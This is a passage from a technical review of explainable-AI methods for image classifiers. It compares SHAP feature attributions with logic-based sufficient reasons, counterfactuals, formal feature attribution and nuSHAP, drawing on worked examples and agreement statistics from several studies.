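| I4 | I1 and I3 occur in the same image | 3.96% | 0.55% |
| I5 | An irrelevant pixel gets the largest value of all, ignoring signs | 1.90% | 0.16% |

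The talk gives the percentages of classifiers, which sound more alarming than the shares of pairs because a classifier counts as having an issue even if only one of its 16 images has it. The last column gives upper limits because the talk's totals may count several cases in one image. The any-bright image is an example of I1 only, since pixel 4 still gets the largest value.

For I5, Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier that outputs "yes" when pixel 4 is bright and exactly two of pixels 1, 2 and 3 are bright. It labels the all-bright image "no". Keeping pixels 1, 2 and 3 bright guarantees that answer, and darkening any one of them flips it, so pixel 4 is irrelevant to the logic-based explanation. When the pixels not held fixed are filled at random, the SHAP values for "yes" are −23/192 for each of pixels 1, 2 and 3, and 11/64 for pixel 4. Pixel 4 has the largest value because keeping it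 bright doubles the chance of a "yes", except when the other three pixels are all kept bright.

A pixel can belong to a sufficient reason and still have a SHAP value of 0. This happens in an example with three pixels, each either dark or bright. When pixel 3 is dark, the classifier answers "yes" if pixel 1 is bright and "no" otherwise. When pixel 3 is bright, it uses pixel 2 in the same way. If all three pixels are bright, the answer is "yes" and the sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The SHAP values of pixels 1, 2 and 3 are 1/8, 3/8 and 0.

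These examples are tiny, but Huang and Marques-Silva prove that similar ones exist for larger numbers of features. To extend the switch example, they take two copies of any non-constant classifier, give each its own pixels, and add one pixel that selects which copy's output to use. If both copies receive the same picture and output "yes", the selecting pixel is relevant but its SHAP value is exactly zero.

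A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), looks for I2 in classifiers that other researchers had published or that come from public data, none of which take images as input. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, I2 occurs for 151 of the 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%. In a tree for classifying fruit as ripe or not, it occurs for 82 of 486, or 16.8%. In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, it occurs for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested.

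### Does an irrelevant pixel deserve a zero?

Premise 3 is the one a defender of SHAP can reject, because an irrelevant pixel can still change the average output, and SHAP measures those changes.

In the any-bright example, pixel 1 decides the answer for two of the sixteen possible images, the all-dark one and the one where only pixel 1 is bright. Random filling averages over many images, including these two, so pixel 1 changes the worth of some sets of pixels. This means it isn't a null player, and SHAP can give it −11/192 without breaking any axiom. Relevance is narrower because it depends on what could keep or flip the answer for one particular image.

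Even for that one image, "absolutely unimportant" seems too strong. Darkening pixel 4 flips the answer only because pixels 1, 2 and 3 are dark. If pixel 1 were bright, darkening pixel 4 alone would not flip the answer, and the only counterfactual would be {1, 4}. So a pixel that belongs to no minimal set can still affect which sets are minimal.

A pixel can be irrelevant because it already favours the answer the classifier didn't give. In the any-bright image, pixel 1 is dark, which is the best value it could have for getting a "no", so nobody who wanted to flip the answer would need to change it. SHAP colours it blue for much the same reason, as evidence for "no". Likewise, pixel 4 in the I5 example favours "yes" in an image labelled "no". Someone who looked only for evidence for "no" in that image would find pixels 1, 2 and 3, which are the sufficient reason.

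*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), by the same two researchers, rejects this defence based on signs, arguing that an irrelevant feature plays no part in setting or changing the prediction, whatever the sign of its SHAP value. The defence also has exceptions. One of their classifiers outputs "yes" when pixel 1 is bright and at least one of pixels 2 and 3 is bright. If only pixel 3 is bright, the answer is "no" and {1} is the only sufficient reason. Pixel 2 still gets −1/24, which counts in favour of "no", although its brightness makes no difference when pixel 3 is bright. Considering signs therefore makes some of the examples less troubling, but it doesn't make SHAP agree with relevance.

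The defense that SHAP values are averages is also less convincing for I3. The switch pixel raises the worth by 1/4 when only pixel 2 is present and lowers it by 1/4 when only pixel 1 is. These effects cancel, so the pixel's SHAP value is zero. The pixel has an effect by SHAP's own standard, but in the heatmap it looks the same as a pixel that the classifier never reads. The criticism that SHAP misleads people seems fair here, at least if the software shows the values without a warning.

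### Objections and answers

Huang and Marques-Silva answer several unattributed objections to their earlier reports. One is that relevance depends on defining explanations as minimal by inclusion. They show that a feature irrelevant under this definition is also irrelevant if only explanations with the fewest features count.

Another objection is that SHAP has other versions, such as those that use a baseline. They reply that their initial experiments found even more issues with baselines, but they give no figures. In the any-bright image, the SHAP values agree with relevance if the baseline is dark, but a bright baseline gives the only relevant pixel a value of zero.

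Critics also said that the counterexamples were artificial. Huang and Marques-Silva point to the published decision trees and add that one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. One counterexample does refute the theory that Shapley values always follow relevance, but it doesn't show how often they fail to do so for images. The calculations also treat every combination of values as equally likely, and for a photograph nearly every combination looks like static. SHAP users usually fill in missing pixels from real images or a baseline instead, so we can't assume the percentages hold for images.

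The most fundamental objection is that the two methods measure different things, so they don't have to agree. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of disagreements between scoring methods. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that Shapley values can be zero for a decisive feature and largest for an irrelevant one, so they can't see any interpretation of these values that wouldn't mislead people.

They also point out that irrelevant features never appear in minimal adversarial examples. This only restates the definition of relevance, because they measure distance by the number of features changed, which makes these examples the same as logic-based counterfactuals.

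One possible meaning of Shapley values comes from statistics. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi et al., 2023) links them to tests of conditional independence, which check whether a feature adds information about the output once certain other features are known. For two-class classifiers, the paper proves that the marginal contributions bound the expected p-values of these tests from below and above. It wasn't a reply to Huang and Marques-Silva, but its result gives Shapley values a precise meaning unrelated to sufficient reasons. People looking at a heatmap probably don't have that meaning in mind.

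Some users of SHAP defend it by pointing to its record. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote one such defence, which acknowledges SHAP's known limitations but cites its wide use and its contributions to discoveries in leading journals. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. This is reasonable, but researchers would have to check what each study used SHAP for. The conclusions of a study that used it to describe average effects are less in doubt than those of a study that used it to decide which inputs could be ignored.

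### What the values can't tell us about changed inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, criticise SHAP without relying on the idea of relevance. They ask whether a person can use SHAP values to predict what a model will do if a feature changes. For example, a person might want to know whether the score would rise if a pixel were slightly brighter, or whether the model responds to a watermark on an X-ray at all.

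Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the values add up to the change in score from the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Completeness causes trouble even with a single pixel. Suppose its brightness is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline is 0, and two models both score 0 at the baseline and 0.8 for the actual image. The first model's score rises steadily with brightness. The second model's score climbs to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.6 and then falls, passing through 0.8 at the pixel's actual brightness. The SHAP value is 0.8 for both models, even though making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

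Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user looks only at the values and decides which of two behaviours the model shows near the input. The test measures how often the user is right when the model has the first behaviour and how often when it has the second, taking the worst rate over all models with that behaviour in each case. Tossing a coin gives a rate of one half in both cases. For a sufficiently rich class of models, no rule based on the values is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

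The explanations can conflict because of the distance between the image and the baseline. A flexible model can behave in almost any way between the two, which changes the SHAP values without changing how the model behaves near the image. Networks with ReLUs are flexible enough for the theorem to apply. The features also have to vary continuously, although the researchers say that a similar proof would work for features with more than a few separate values. The theorem does not cover pixels that can only be black or white.

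This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for every network, though a particular trained network may still behave as its SHAP values suggest. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report average-case failures, in theory for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets that included images. They warn against interpretations like one in a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

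They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on changed inputs. A logic-based counterfactual fits this advice quite well because it answers one specific question about changes, but it wouldn't show whether a slightly brighter pixel would raise the score.

### Repairing the game

Marques-Silva attributes the problem to the cooperative game that SHAP uses, not to Shapley's rule for dividing the payoff. The proposed fixes therefore keep the rule and replace the game's value function.

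The mildest repair deals with classifiers whose labels are numbers. In one example, a decision tree with three features can output 0, 1, 4 or 7, and it outputs 1 for the input in question. Feature 1 alone guarantees that answer, but the SHAP values are 0, 1/12 and −1/2. If the labels 4 and 7 become 2 and 3, the values change to 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, although the explanation of why the answer is 1 should stay the same. The repaired value function is

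*w*<sub>s</sub>(*S*) = the probability that the label stays the same when only the pixels in *S* are kept

which gives the three features 1/2, 0 and 0. SHAP pictures for images usually explain the score of one class, so they rarely have this problem in the first place. For classifiers that only answer "yes" or "no", Marques-Silva acknowledges that the issues remain. In the any-bright image the new function gives exactly the old values, −11/192 and 15/64.

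A more thorough repair replaces the probability with a test of sufficiency:

*w*<sub>a</sub>(*S*) = 1 if keeping the pixels in *S* guarantees the label, and 0 otherwise

A pixel's value is then the share of orders in which its arrival completes a guarantee. Political scientists have used games like this since the 1950s to measure how often one voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The repair changes all three of the earlier examples:

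| Image | SHAP, random filling | Sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|
| Any-bright classifier, only pixel 4 bright | −11/192, −11/192, −11/192, 15/64 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Exactly two of pixels 1–3 and pixel 4, all bright | −23/192, −23/192, −23/192, 11/64 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Pixel 3 as a switch, all bright | 1/8, 3/8, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

A pixel now gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. If adding a pixel to a set completes a guarantee of the label, the enlarged set must contain a sufficient reason that includes that pixel. Adding pixels never destroys a guarantee, so contributions can't cancel. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also defines a game based on counterfactuals, in which a set scores 1 if letting its pixels vary can flip the label. This game gives each pixel the same SHAP value, because a set can flip the label exactly when the pixels outside it don't guarantee the label. The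 pixel that completes a guarantee in one order therefore completes a possible flip in the reverse order.

The repair works by building premise 3 into the value function, so people who reject that premise won't find it persuasive. It also discards information. No value is negative, so the heatmap can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. A set of pixels that preserves the label in all but one of 2<sup>784</sup> images gets a value of zero. If a prediction had only one sufficient reason, containing 500 pixels, each pixel in it would get 1/500 and the heatmap would show a uniform patch.

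Whether a pixel is relevant can also depend on how much the output must move to count as changed. Létoffé and colleagues have to make this choice when they extend the argument to models that output a number, including continuous ones. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.75 whenever pixel 1 is bright. When pixel 1 is dark, the score is 1 if pixel 2 is bright and 0 if pixel 2 is dark. For an image with both pixels bright, SHAP with random filling gives pixel 1 a value of 0 and pixel 2 a value of 1/8. If the exact score must stay the same, pixel 1 is sufficient and pixel 2 is irrelevant. If only the label must stay the same, with "yes" for any score above 0.5, either pixel is sufficient and both are relevant.

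### nuSHAP

Computing values for the sufficiency game takes a very large number of sufficiency checks, and a single check on a neural network can be slow. nuSHAP, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced and Létoffé and colleagues describe in their 2026 overview, checks sufficiency against a sample of images instead:

1. It takes a collection of inputs with the classifier's label for each, such as the training data or inputs generated for the purpose.
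2. It puts the features in a random order and adds them one at a time.
3. After each addition, it looks for an input in the collection that matches the original on all the features added so far but has a different label. If there is none, the set counts as sufficient.
4. It credits the feature that made the set sufficient, repeats this for many orders, and averages the results.

Marques-Silva's talk gives a sample small enough to check by hand. The image to explain has four bright pixels and the label "yes", and the sample contains six others:

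| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Pixel 1 is never bright in a "no" image, and pixels 2 and 4 are never both bright in one, so {1} and {2, 4} both count as sufficient reasons. The sufficiency game gives pixels 1 to 4 the values 2/3, 1/6, 0 and 1/6.

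But all of these labels also fit a classifier that copies pixel 1. That classifier would give a "no" to an image with pixel 1 dark and the rest bright, which the sample doesn't include. So {2, 4} doesn't guarantee the prediction, and pixels 2 and 4 are irrelevant. nuSHAP would then give non-zero values to two irrelevant pixels, which is issue I1, the most common of the faults it was meant to remove. The link between nuSHAP values and relevance holds for the sample but not necessarily for the classifier.

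The averaging also adds some error, although nuSHAP can limit it. With the settings in the experiments, each estimate has at least a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the correct value for the sample. That is precise for a table with ten features, but the values for an MNIST digit add up to 1 over 784 pixels, so the average pixel gets about 0.0013, less than the margin of error. nuSHAP can identify pixels with much larger values, but its ranking of the rest may be mostly noise.

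To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had drawn. The two tools' rankings of the top five pixels still had almost nothing in common. Marques-Silva concludes that SHAP's results are "of very poor quality". The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the tools estimate different quantities and would often disagree even if both were exact.

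## How often the two kinds of explanation pick the same pixels

SHAP gives each pixel one number, but a single prediction can have thousands of sufficient reasons and counterfactuals. Boumazouza and colleagues listed the counterfactuals for randomly chosen MNIST images with ASTERYX, which explains a random forest trained to imitate the classifier. Each classifier recognised one digit, and the number of counterfactuals varied enormously from image to image:

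| Digit the classifier recognises | Fewest per image | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 35,790 | 285,219 |
| 2 | 13 | 63,916 | 546,005 |
| 5 | 10 | 99,174 | 633,416 |
| 6 | 15 | 79,520 | 640,868 |
| 8 | 6 | 4,846 | 65,554 |

The numbers of sufficient reasons were reportedly of the same order of magnitude. Photographs can have several explanations too. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) looks for minimal sets of image regions that keep at least 90% of a network's original score after the program blurs everything else. It notes that one photograph often has more than one such set.

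To compare so many sets with a heatmap, researchers first turn them into a score for each pixel.

### Turning sets into scores

ASTERYX has two main scores for the pixels of a single image. Feature involvement is the share of explanations that contain the pixel:

involvement of pixel *i* = (number of explanations that contain *i*) / (number of explanations)

A pixel's feature responsibility is 1 divided by the average size of the explanations that contain it, so pixels that appear in small explanations score highest. ASTERYX can compute both scores from either the sufficient reasons or the counterfactuals.

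Two years later, *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) defined a pixel's formal feature attribution (FFA) as the share of all sufficient reasons for a prediction that contain that pixel. This is the same formula as involvement over sufficient reasons, but Yu and colleagues take the sufficient reasons from the classifier itself, while ASTERYX takes them from the forest.

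In the four-pixel example, the all-bright image has the sufficient reasons {1, 4} and {3, 4} and the counterfactuals {4} and {1, 3}. Its scores are:

| Score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement, sufficient reasons (FFA) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Involvement, counterfactuals | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility, sufficient reasons | 1/2 | none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
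| Responsibility, counterfactuals | 1/2 | none | 1/2 | 1 |
| SHAP, random filling | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 11/24 |

FFA ranks the pixels as SHAP does, with pixel 4 first, pixels 1 and 3 tied, and pixel 2 at zero. Involvement over counterfactuals doesn't separate pixel 4 from pixels 1 and 3, because each of the three is in one of the two counterfactuals. Responsibility puts pixel 4 first when computed over counterfactuals, but not when computed over sufficient reasons. So even in this example, whether a logic-based score agrees with SHAP depends on which score we pick.

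A pixel that appears in a single two-pixel counterfactual also has a higher responsibility score (1/2) than one that appears in thousands of three-pixel counterfactuals (1/3).

### Overlap among the top pixels

The earliest of these comparisons avoided scoring the sets. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, a collection of small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score, to tell real MNIST digits from generated ones. They reduced each pixel to 16 levels of brightness and then compared explanations for 100 random images:

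1. They found the 100 smallest counterfactuals for the image and pooled their pixels, which gave about 60 pixels on average.
2. They took the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP values, ignoring signs.
3. They calculated what share of the pixels was in both groups.

On average, the two kinds of explanation shared 40% of their pixels, or about 24 out of 60. Two random groups of 60 pixels from a 784-pixel image would share about 8%, or between four and five pixels.

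In a repeat of the test with a classifier that separates 3s from 5s, the pooled counterfactuals covered about 38 pixels, and 60% of those pixels were among SHAP's top pixels, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Chance agreement is probably higher than these figures suggest, because boosted trees don't use every pixel. The second classifier had 50 trees with at most seven tests each, so it could use no more than 350 pixels. If both methods picked at random from 350 pixels, they would share 11% of their picks, far below 60%. But trees often test the same pixel more than once. If this classifier used only 100 different pixels, random picks would share 38%, and the 60% overlap would be much less impressive.

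The experiment uses small counterfactuals, so it mostly tests whether SHAP finds the pixels the prediction depends on most directly. A pixel that can flip the label by itself, for example, belongs to every sufficient reason, so its FFA is 1, the highest possible value. The experiment provides little evidence about pixels that appear only in large counterfactuals.

Some of the pictures show where the agreement comes from. SHAP and the trees' own importance scores both highlighted a belt of pixels across the upper middle of the 3s and 5s, and for one 5, most of these pixels were one-pixel counterfactuals. For a real 6 in the other experiment, SHAP also highlighted pixels in the middle of the image, many of which could flip the label only in pairs. SHAP's heatmap doesn't distinguish these from pixels that can flip the label alone.

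On about 100 images, Boumazouza and colleagues compared the pixels with the highest involvement scores in ASTERYX to those SHAP ranked highest. The results coincided in 20% to 46% of cases. They don't report whether the involvement scores came from sufficient reasons or counterfactuals, or how many pixels they compared per image. Two random lists of ten pixels would share about 1% of their pixels and two random lists of 200 would share 26%, so an overlap of 20% could be strong agreement or no better than chance. The forest may also account for some of the mismatch.

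The two teams describe similar numbers differently. Ignatiev and colleagues call a 40% overlap a "significant correlation", and in their introduction they call it strong. Boumazouza and colleagues say only that the results coincide in 20% to 46% of cases and that their pictures confirm this.

An overlap of 24 pixels out of 60 is much more than chance would produce, so the methods probably pick up some of the same behaviour. But the other 36 pixels differ, so someone who saw only one of the two pictures would miss most of the pixels the other marks as important.

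### Ranking every pixel

Yu and colleagues compared whole pixel rankings instead of only the top pixels. They trained boosted trees to separate 1s from 3s, 1s from 7s, and chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia from normal ones. They explained 15 test images from each collection, both at the original size of 28 by 28 pixels and shrunk to 10 by 10.

To calculate FFA exactly, a program has to find every sufficient reason, which was feasible only for the shrunken images. For the larger ones, the researchers used an approximation based on the hitting-set result:

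1. The program proposes a set of pixels that overlaps every sufficient reason found so far.
2. A solver checks whether changing those pixels can flip the label.
3. If it can, the set is a counterfactual, and the program records it so as not to propose it again.
4. If it can't, the pixels outside the set guarantee the label. The program removes unnecessary pixels from them until it has a new sufficient reason.
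5. Whenever the program stops, it calculates each pixel's share of the sufficient reasons found up to then.

The program searches for counterfactuals and yields sufficient reasons as a by-product. Yu and colleagues chose this direction because the program starts with no information about the image, so many of its early proposals fail, and each failure produces a sufficient reason.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of pixels and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order, −1 if all are reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They also used rank-biased overlap (RBO), which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. The table shows how well each method matched FFA:

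| Images | LIME, tau | SHAP, tau | FFA after 10 seconds, tau | SHAP, RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3, 10 × 10 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 7, 10 × 10 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| X-rays, 10 × 10 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 1 or 3, 28 × 28 | −0.80 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 1 or 7, 28 × 28 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| X-rays, 28 × 28 | −0.66 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.48 means that SHAP and FFA put 74% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.24 means 62%. This agreement is moderate at best, but better than on tabular data, where SHAP's tau ranged from −0.39 to 0.27 across 11 datasets.

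LIME's −0.80 is hard to take at face value, because it would mean that LIME orders 90% of pixel pairs the opposite way from FFA. Ties may partly explain the low value. With 25 trees of depth 3 for each of the two classes, the classifier can test at most 350 of the 784 pixels, so more than half of the image has an FFA of exactly zero. The result then depends a lot on how the calculation treats pairs of pixels tied at zero.

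Exact values weren't available for the larger images, so the reference was the approximation after two hours. This favours the ten-second version of FFA in the table, because it is an early stage of the same kind of search. The reference may also differ considerably from the exact values. On the small images of 1s and 3s, the approximation had a tau of only 0.80 with the exact values after 20 minutes, and the larger images have many more pixels. Yu and colleagues say they don't know whether the approximation converges quickly in general.

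They also measured the total difference between the FFA scores and the absolute SHAP values, after scaling the latter to lie between 0 and 1. The total difference was between 8 and 18 on the small images and between 23 and 32 on the large ones. These totals are hard to interpret because the two scores aren't on a common scale. In the four-pixel example, the scaled SHAP values are 2/11, 0, 2/11 and 1, and the FFA values are 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. The total difference is 0.64, although the rankings are identical.

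Yu and colleagues conclude that the scores from LIME and SHAP are "quite erroneous". Ignatiev co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 one that found a strong correlation with SHAP. The experiments differ, so the conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, but much of the change in tone comes from Yu and colleagues treating FFA as the correct answer.

### Whether FFA can serve as the standard

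FFA has several advantages as a standard. Its definition is exact, it gives zero to all irrelevant pixels and no others, it is easy to explain to non-experts, and it doesn't require filling in missing pixels. Yu and colleagues are careful to say in their final sentence that we need fast approximations "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure".

There are other ways to turn sufficient reasons into scores. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, compare three of them:

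- The Holler-Packel index counts the sufficient reasons that contain a feature. Within one image, it gives the same ranking as FFA.
- The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but a sufficient reason with ten features adds only 1/10 to the score of each. It corresponds to a weighted version of FFA that Yu and colleagues also define.
- The responsibility index looks only at the smallest sufficient reason that contains the feature and divides 1 by its size.

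The first two come from research on voting power and the third from work on causation. Biradar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a loan model, which we can translate into pixels. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if pixels 1 and 2 are both bright, or if pixel 3 is bright, or if pixel 4 is bright. For an all-bright image, the sufficient reasons are {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, and the scores are:

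| Score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted FFA | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, random filling | 5/192 | 5/192 | 13/192 | 13/192 |

Pixel 3 alone guarantees the answer, while pixel 1 does so only together with pixel 2, so it seems reasonable to rank pixel 3 higher. SHAP and two of the three logic-based scores do this. If we used FFA as the standard, we would count this ranking against SHAP.

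The weighting may not matter much in practice. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues put FFA and weighted FFA on the same scale and found them almost identical.

A more serious problem for images is that FFA counts near-duplicate explanations separately. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if pixel B is bright, or if pixel A and at least one of nine neighbouring pixels are bright. For an all-bright image, the ten sufficient reasons are {B} and nine pairs, each made up of A and one neighbour. FFA gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, even though B is sufficient alone. Weighted FFA still gives 0.45 to A and 0.1 to B. SHAP ranks B above A, whether missing pixels are filled with random values or dark ones. Neighbouring pixels in real images are often interchangeable in this way, so a pixel's high FFA may partly reflect how many versions of the same explanation include it.

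Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their three indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, much as Shapley did for Shapley values. All three lists require symmetry and a score of zero for irrelevant features. They differ in how a feature's score should respond to the sets that contain it and in what the scores should add up to. For the Holler-Packel index, the scores must add up to the sum, over all features, of the number of sufficient reasons that contain each one. That sum is the total of the index itself, so the axiom comes close to assuming the answer. For the Deegan-Packel index, the scores must add up to the number of sufficient reasons, which is a more natural requirement.

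*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) still describes FFA as an "unbiased" measure of a feature's influence. It is unbiased in that it gives every sufficient reason the same weight, but equal weighting is also a choice, as the examples with pixels 3 and B show.

The tau values of 0.24 to 0.48 measure how far SHAP agrees with one reasonable score, not how accurate SHAP is. Better evidence that SHAP is wrong about a particular image would be pixels that every logic-based score treats the same way, such as irrelevant pixels with large SHAP values. Even then, the conclusion depends on the disputed premise that an irrelevant pixel should get a score of zero.

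### Neural networks

The boosted trees above are much simpler than the networks people normally use for images. For a convolutional neural network trained on MNIST, the closest comparison is between SHAP and nuSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the sufficiency game. Létoffé and colleagues give the detailed figures.

The five highest-ranked pixels from nuSHAP were compared with the five from SHAP on 20 images, using a version of rank-biased overlap (RBO) that gives most weight to the first three places. Two identical lists would score 0.97, and two lists that shared only their third pixel would score about 0.06. The average score was 0.0, and the highest for any image was 0.06. Ranking SHAP's pixels by absolute value instead did not change the results.

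This is essentially no agreement, but comparing only five pixels out of 784 is a very strict test. Two random lists of five would share a pixel in only about one in 30 images. Two heatmaps that highlight the same stroke can still have different pixels in the top five, and neighboring pixels don't count as a match.

The average of the same measure ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across ten tabular datasets. The highest average came from the iris dataset, which has only four features, so any two lists of the top features have to overlap.

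The comparison also does not show how SHAP relates to sets of pixels that a solver has proved sufficient for the network, because nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of images. Boumazouza and colleagues benchmark proven sets in the FAME paper, but against VeriX+, not SHAP.

For networks that classify ordinary photographs, the most recent evidence comes from causal explanations, which test whether a set of pixels is sufficient for the classification by filling in the other pixels in one fixed way. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) argues that causal explanations have all the formal properties of logic-based ones, but testing a single filling generally gives a weaker guarantee.

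Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, compute these sets with a tool called ReX. It divides the photograph into four random regions, masks them in different combinations and runs the network on each result. It then subdivides the regions in the smallest unmasked combination that keeps the label. Repeating this 20 times with different random divisions produces a map of each pixel's responsibility for the label, from which ReX extracts a small set of pixels that is enough to reproduce the label.

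The researchers extracted sets from the heatmaps of other methods as well and compared their sizes. On photographs from ImageNet, the sets covered these average shares of the image:

| Network | ReX | LIME | GradientSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3% | 6% | 29% | 67% |
| ViT | 17% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
| ConvNext | 3% | 5% | 14% | 44% |

Chockler and colleagues didn't measure how many pixels the sets share, but the sets' sizes limit the overlap. On ResNet50, a typical ReX set covers 3% of the image and a typical KernelSHAP set covers 67%. Even if the KernelSHAP set contained every ReX pixel, those pixels would make up only about 5% of it.

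KernelSHAP's results look more like a failed estimate than a different explanation of the network. A good ranking of pixels by importance should score high when pixels are inserted in that order and low when they are deleted in that order. KernelSHAP scored 0.25 for insertion and 0.26 for deletion on ResNet50, and its two scores were similarly close on the other networks. A random ranking would also produce nearly equal scores. Chockler and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP isn't well suited to images. But they ran every tool with its default settings, and KernelSHAP might have done better with more samples or with larger regions instead of individual pixels.

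GradientSHAP's ranking did carry information. It scored 0.65 for insertion, where higher is better, compared with 1.11 for ReX. For deletion, where lower is better, it scored 0.10, compared with 0.34 for ReX. ReX was therefore better at finding pixels that are enough to produce the label, while GradientSHAP was better at finding pixels whose removal changes it.

Chockler and colleagues don't accept low deletion scores as a sign of a good explanation. In one of their photographs, ReX finds four separate sets of pixels that are each enough for the label "starfish". Deleting one set leaves the other three, so the network's score stays high until many pixels are gone. The deletion score was 0.32 for the starfish and 0.1 for a photograph of a bison with only one area of interest. The hitting-set result suggests something similar for logic-based explanations, because a counterfactual has to include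 at least one pixel from every sufficient reason. If an image has several sufficient reasons in different places, any one of them will differ from a counterfactual in most of its pixels, even though both are correct.

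## What studies with images show about clarity and use

Boumazouza and colleagues base their claim that ASTERYX's heatmaps are "simpler, clearer and easier to understand and use" on a single figure. The figure shows four heatmaps from ASTERYX and one from SHAP for each digit. Two of the ASTERYX heatmaps show how often each pixel appears in the explanations (its involvement), and the other two show its responsibility. The paper reports no participants, so the judgement is the researchers' own.

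The figure compares two kinds of heatmap. The sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are in a separate figure, without SHAP for comparison. A heatmap of involvement summarises thousands of sets without showing which pixels belong together, so nobody could use it to pick out a group of pixels that guarantees the label. So even if people found ASTERYX's heatmaps clearer than SHAP's, we still wouldn't know whether they find a sufficient reason clearer.

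The choice of classifier may also make ASTERYX's pictures clearer. Each network only had to recognise one digit, so if it labels a 5 "not an 8", a counterfactual can only change the label to "8". This would help explain why the pixels to invert form a recognisable 8. A classifier with ten labels could switch to any of nine other digits, and the highlighted pixels alone wouldn't show which.

None of the studies below showed the same people both SHAP heatmaps and pixel sets computed by a solver, so their evidence on the claim is indirect. That evidence is stronger the more closely the pictures they tested resemble a solver's output.

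### What "clearer" can mean

Studies of explanations measure several things that could all count as clarity:

- **Preference:** which picture people choose when they see several.
- **Speed:** how long they take to answer a question with the picture's help.
- **Confidence:** how sure they are of their answers, and whether they are surer when they are right.
- **Forward simulation:** how well they can use the explanation to predict what the classifier will output.

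Preferences are easy to collect, but people may prefer a picture that neatly outlines a dog even if the classifier was relying on the grass. Speed and confidence are useful measures only if people's answers are right. Forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output, comes closest to testing whether they have learned something about the classifier, which is presumably what "easier to use" should mean.

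*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that heatmaps mislead people when nobody says which question they answer. Someone looking at a photograph of a husky might wonder why the classifier chose "husky", why it chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", or why it saw a dog at all. Highlighted fur could be a good answer to the shih-tzu question but a poor one to the question about dogs in general. The paper proposes four new measures of explanation quality, but these track how the classifier's scores change when pixels are masked, not what a person understands.

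Logic-based sets are clearer than most heatmaps about which question they answer, because their definitions specify it. But a sufficient reason and a counterfactual can look alike on the page, so the definitions don't help a viewer who doesn't know them.

### Predicting the effect of hiding parts of a photograph

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) report the most encouraging result for sufficient sets in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They divided each photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and looked for minimal sufficient sets of patches. A set counted as sufficient if the network was at least 90% as confident with every other patch blacked out as it was with the whole photograph.

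Of the 50,000 photographs they analysed, 80% had a set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image. Many had more than one. The researchers report an average of about two sets per photograph if the sets can't share any patches, and about five if they can share one. (Another table in the paper gives 79% of photographs only one set without shared patches, which is hard to reconcile with an average of two.)

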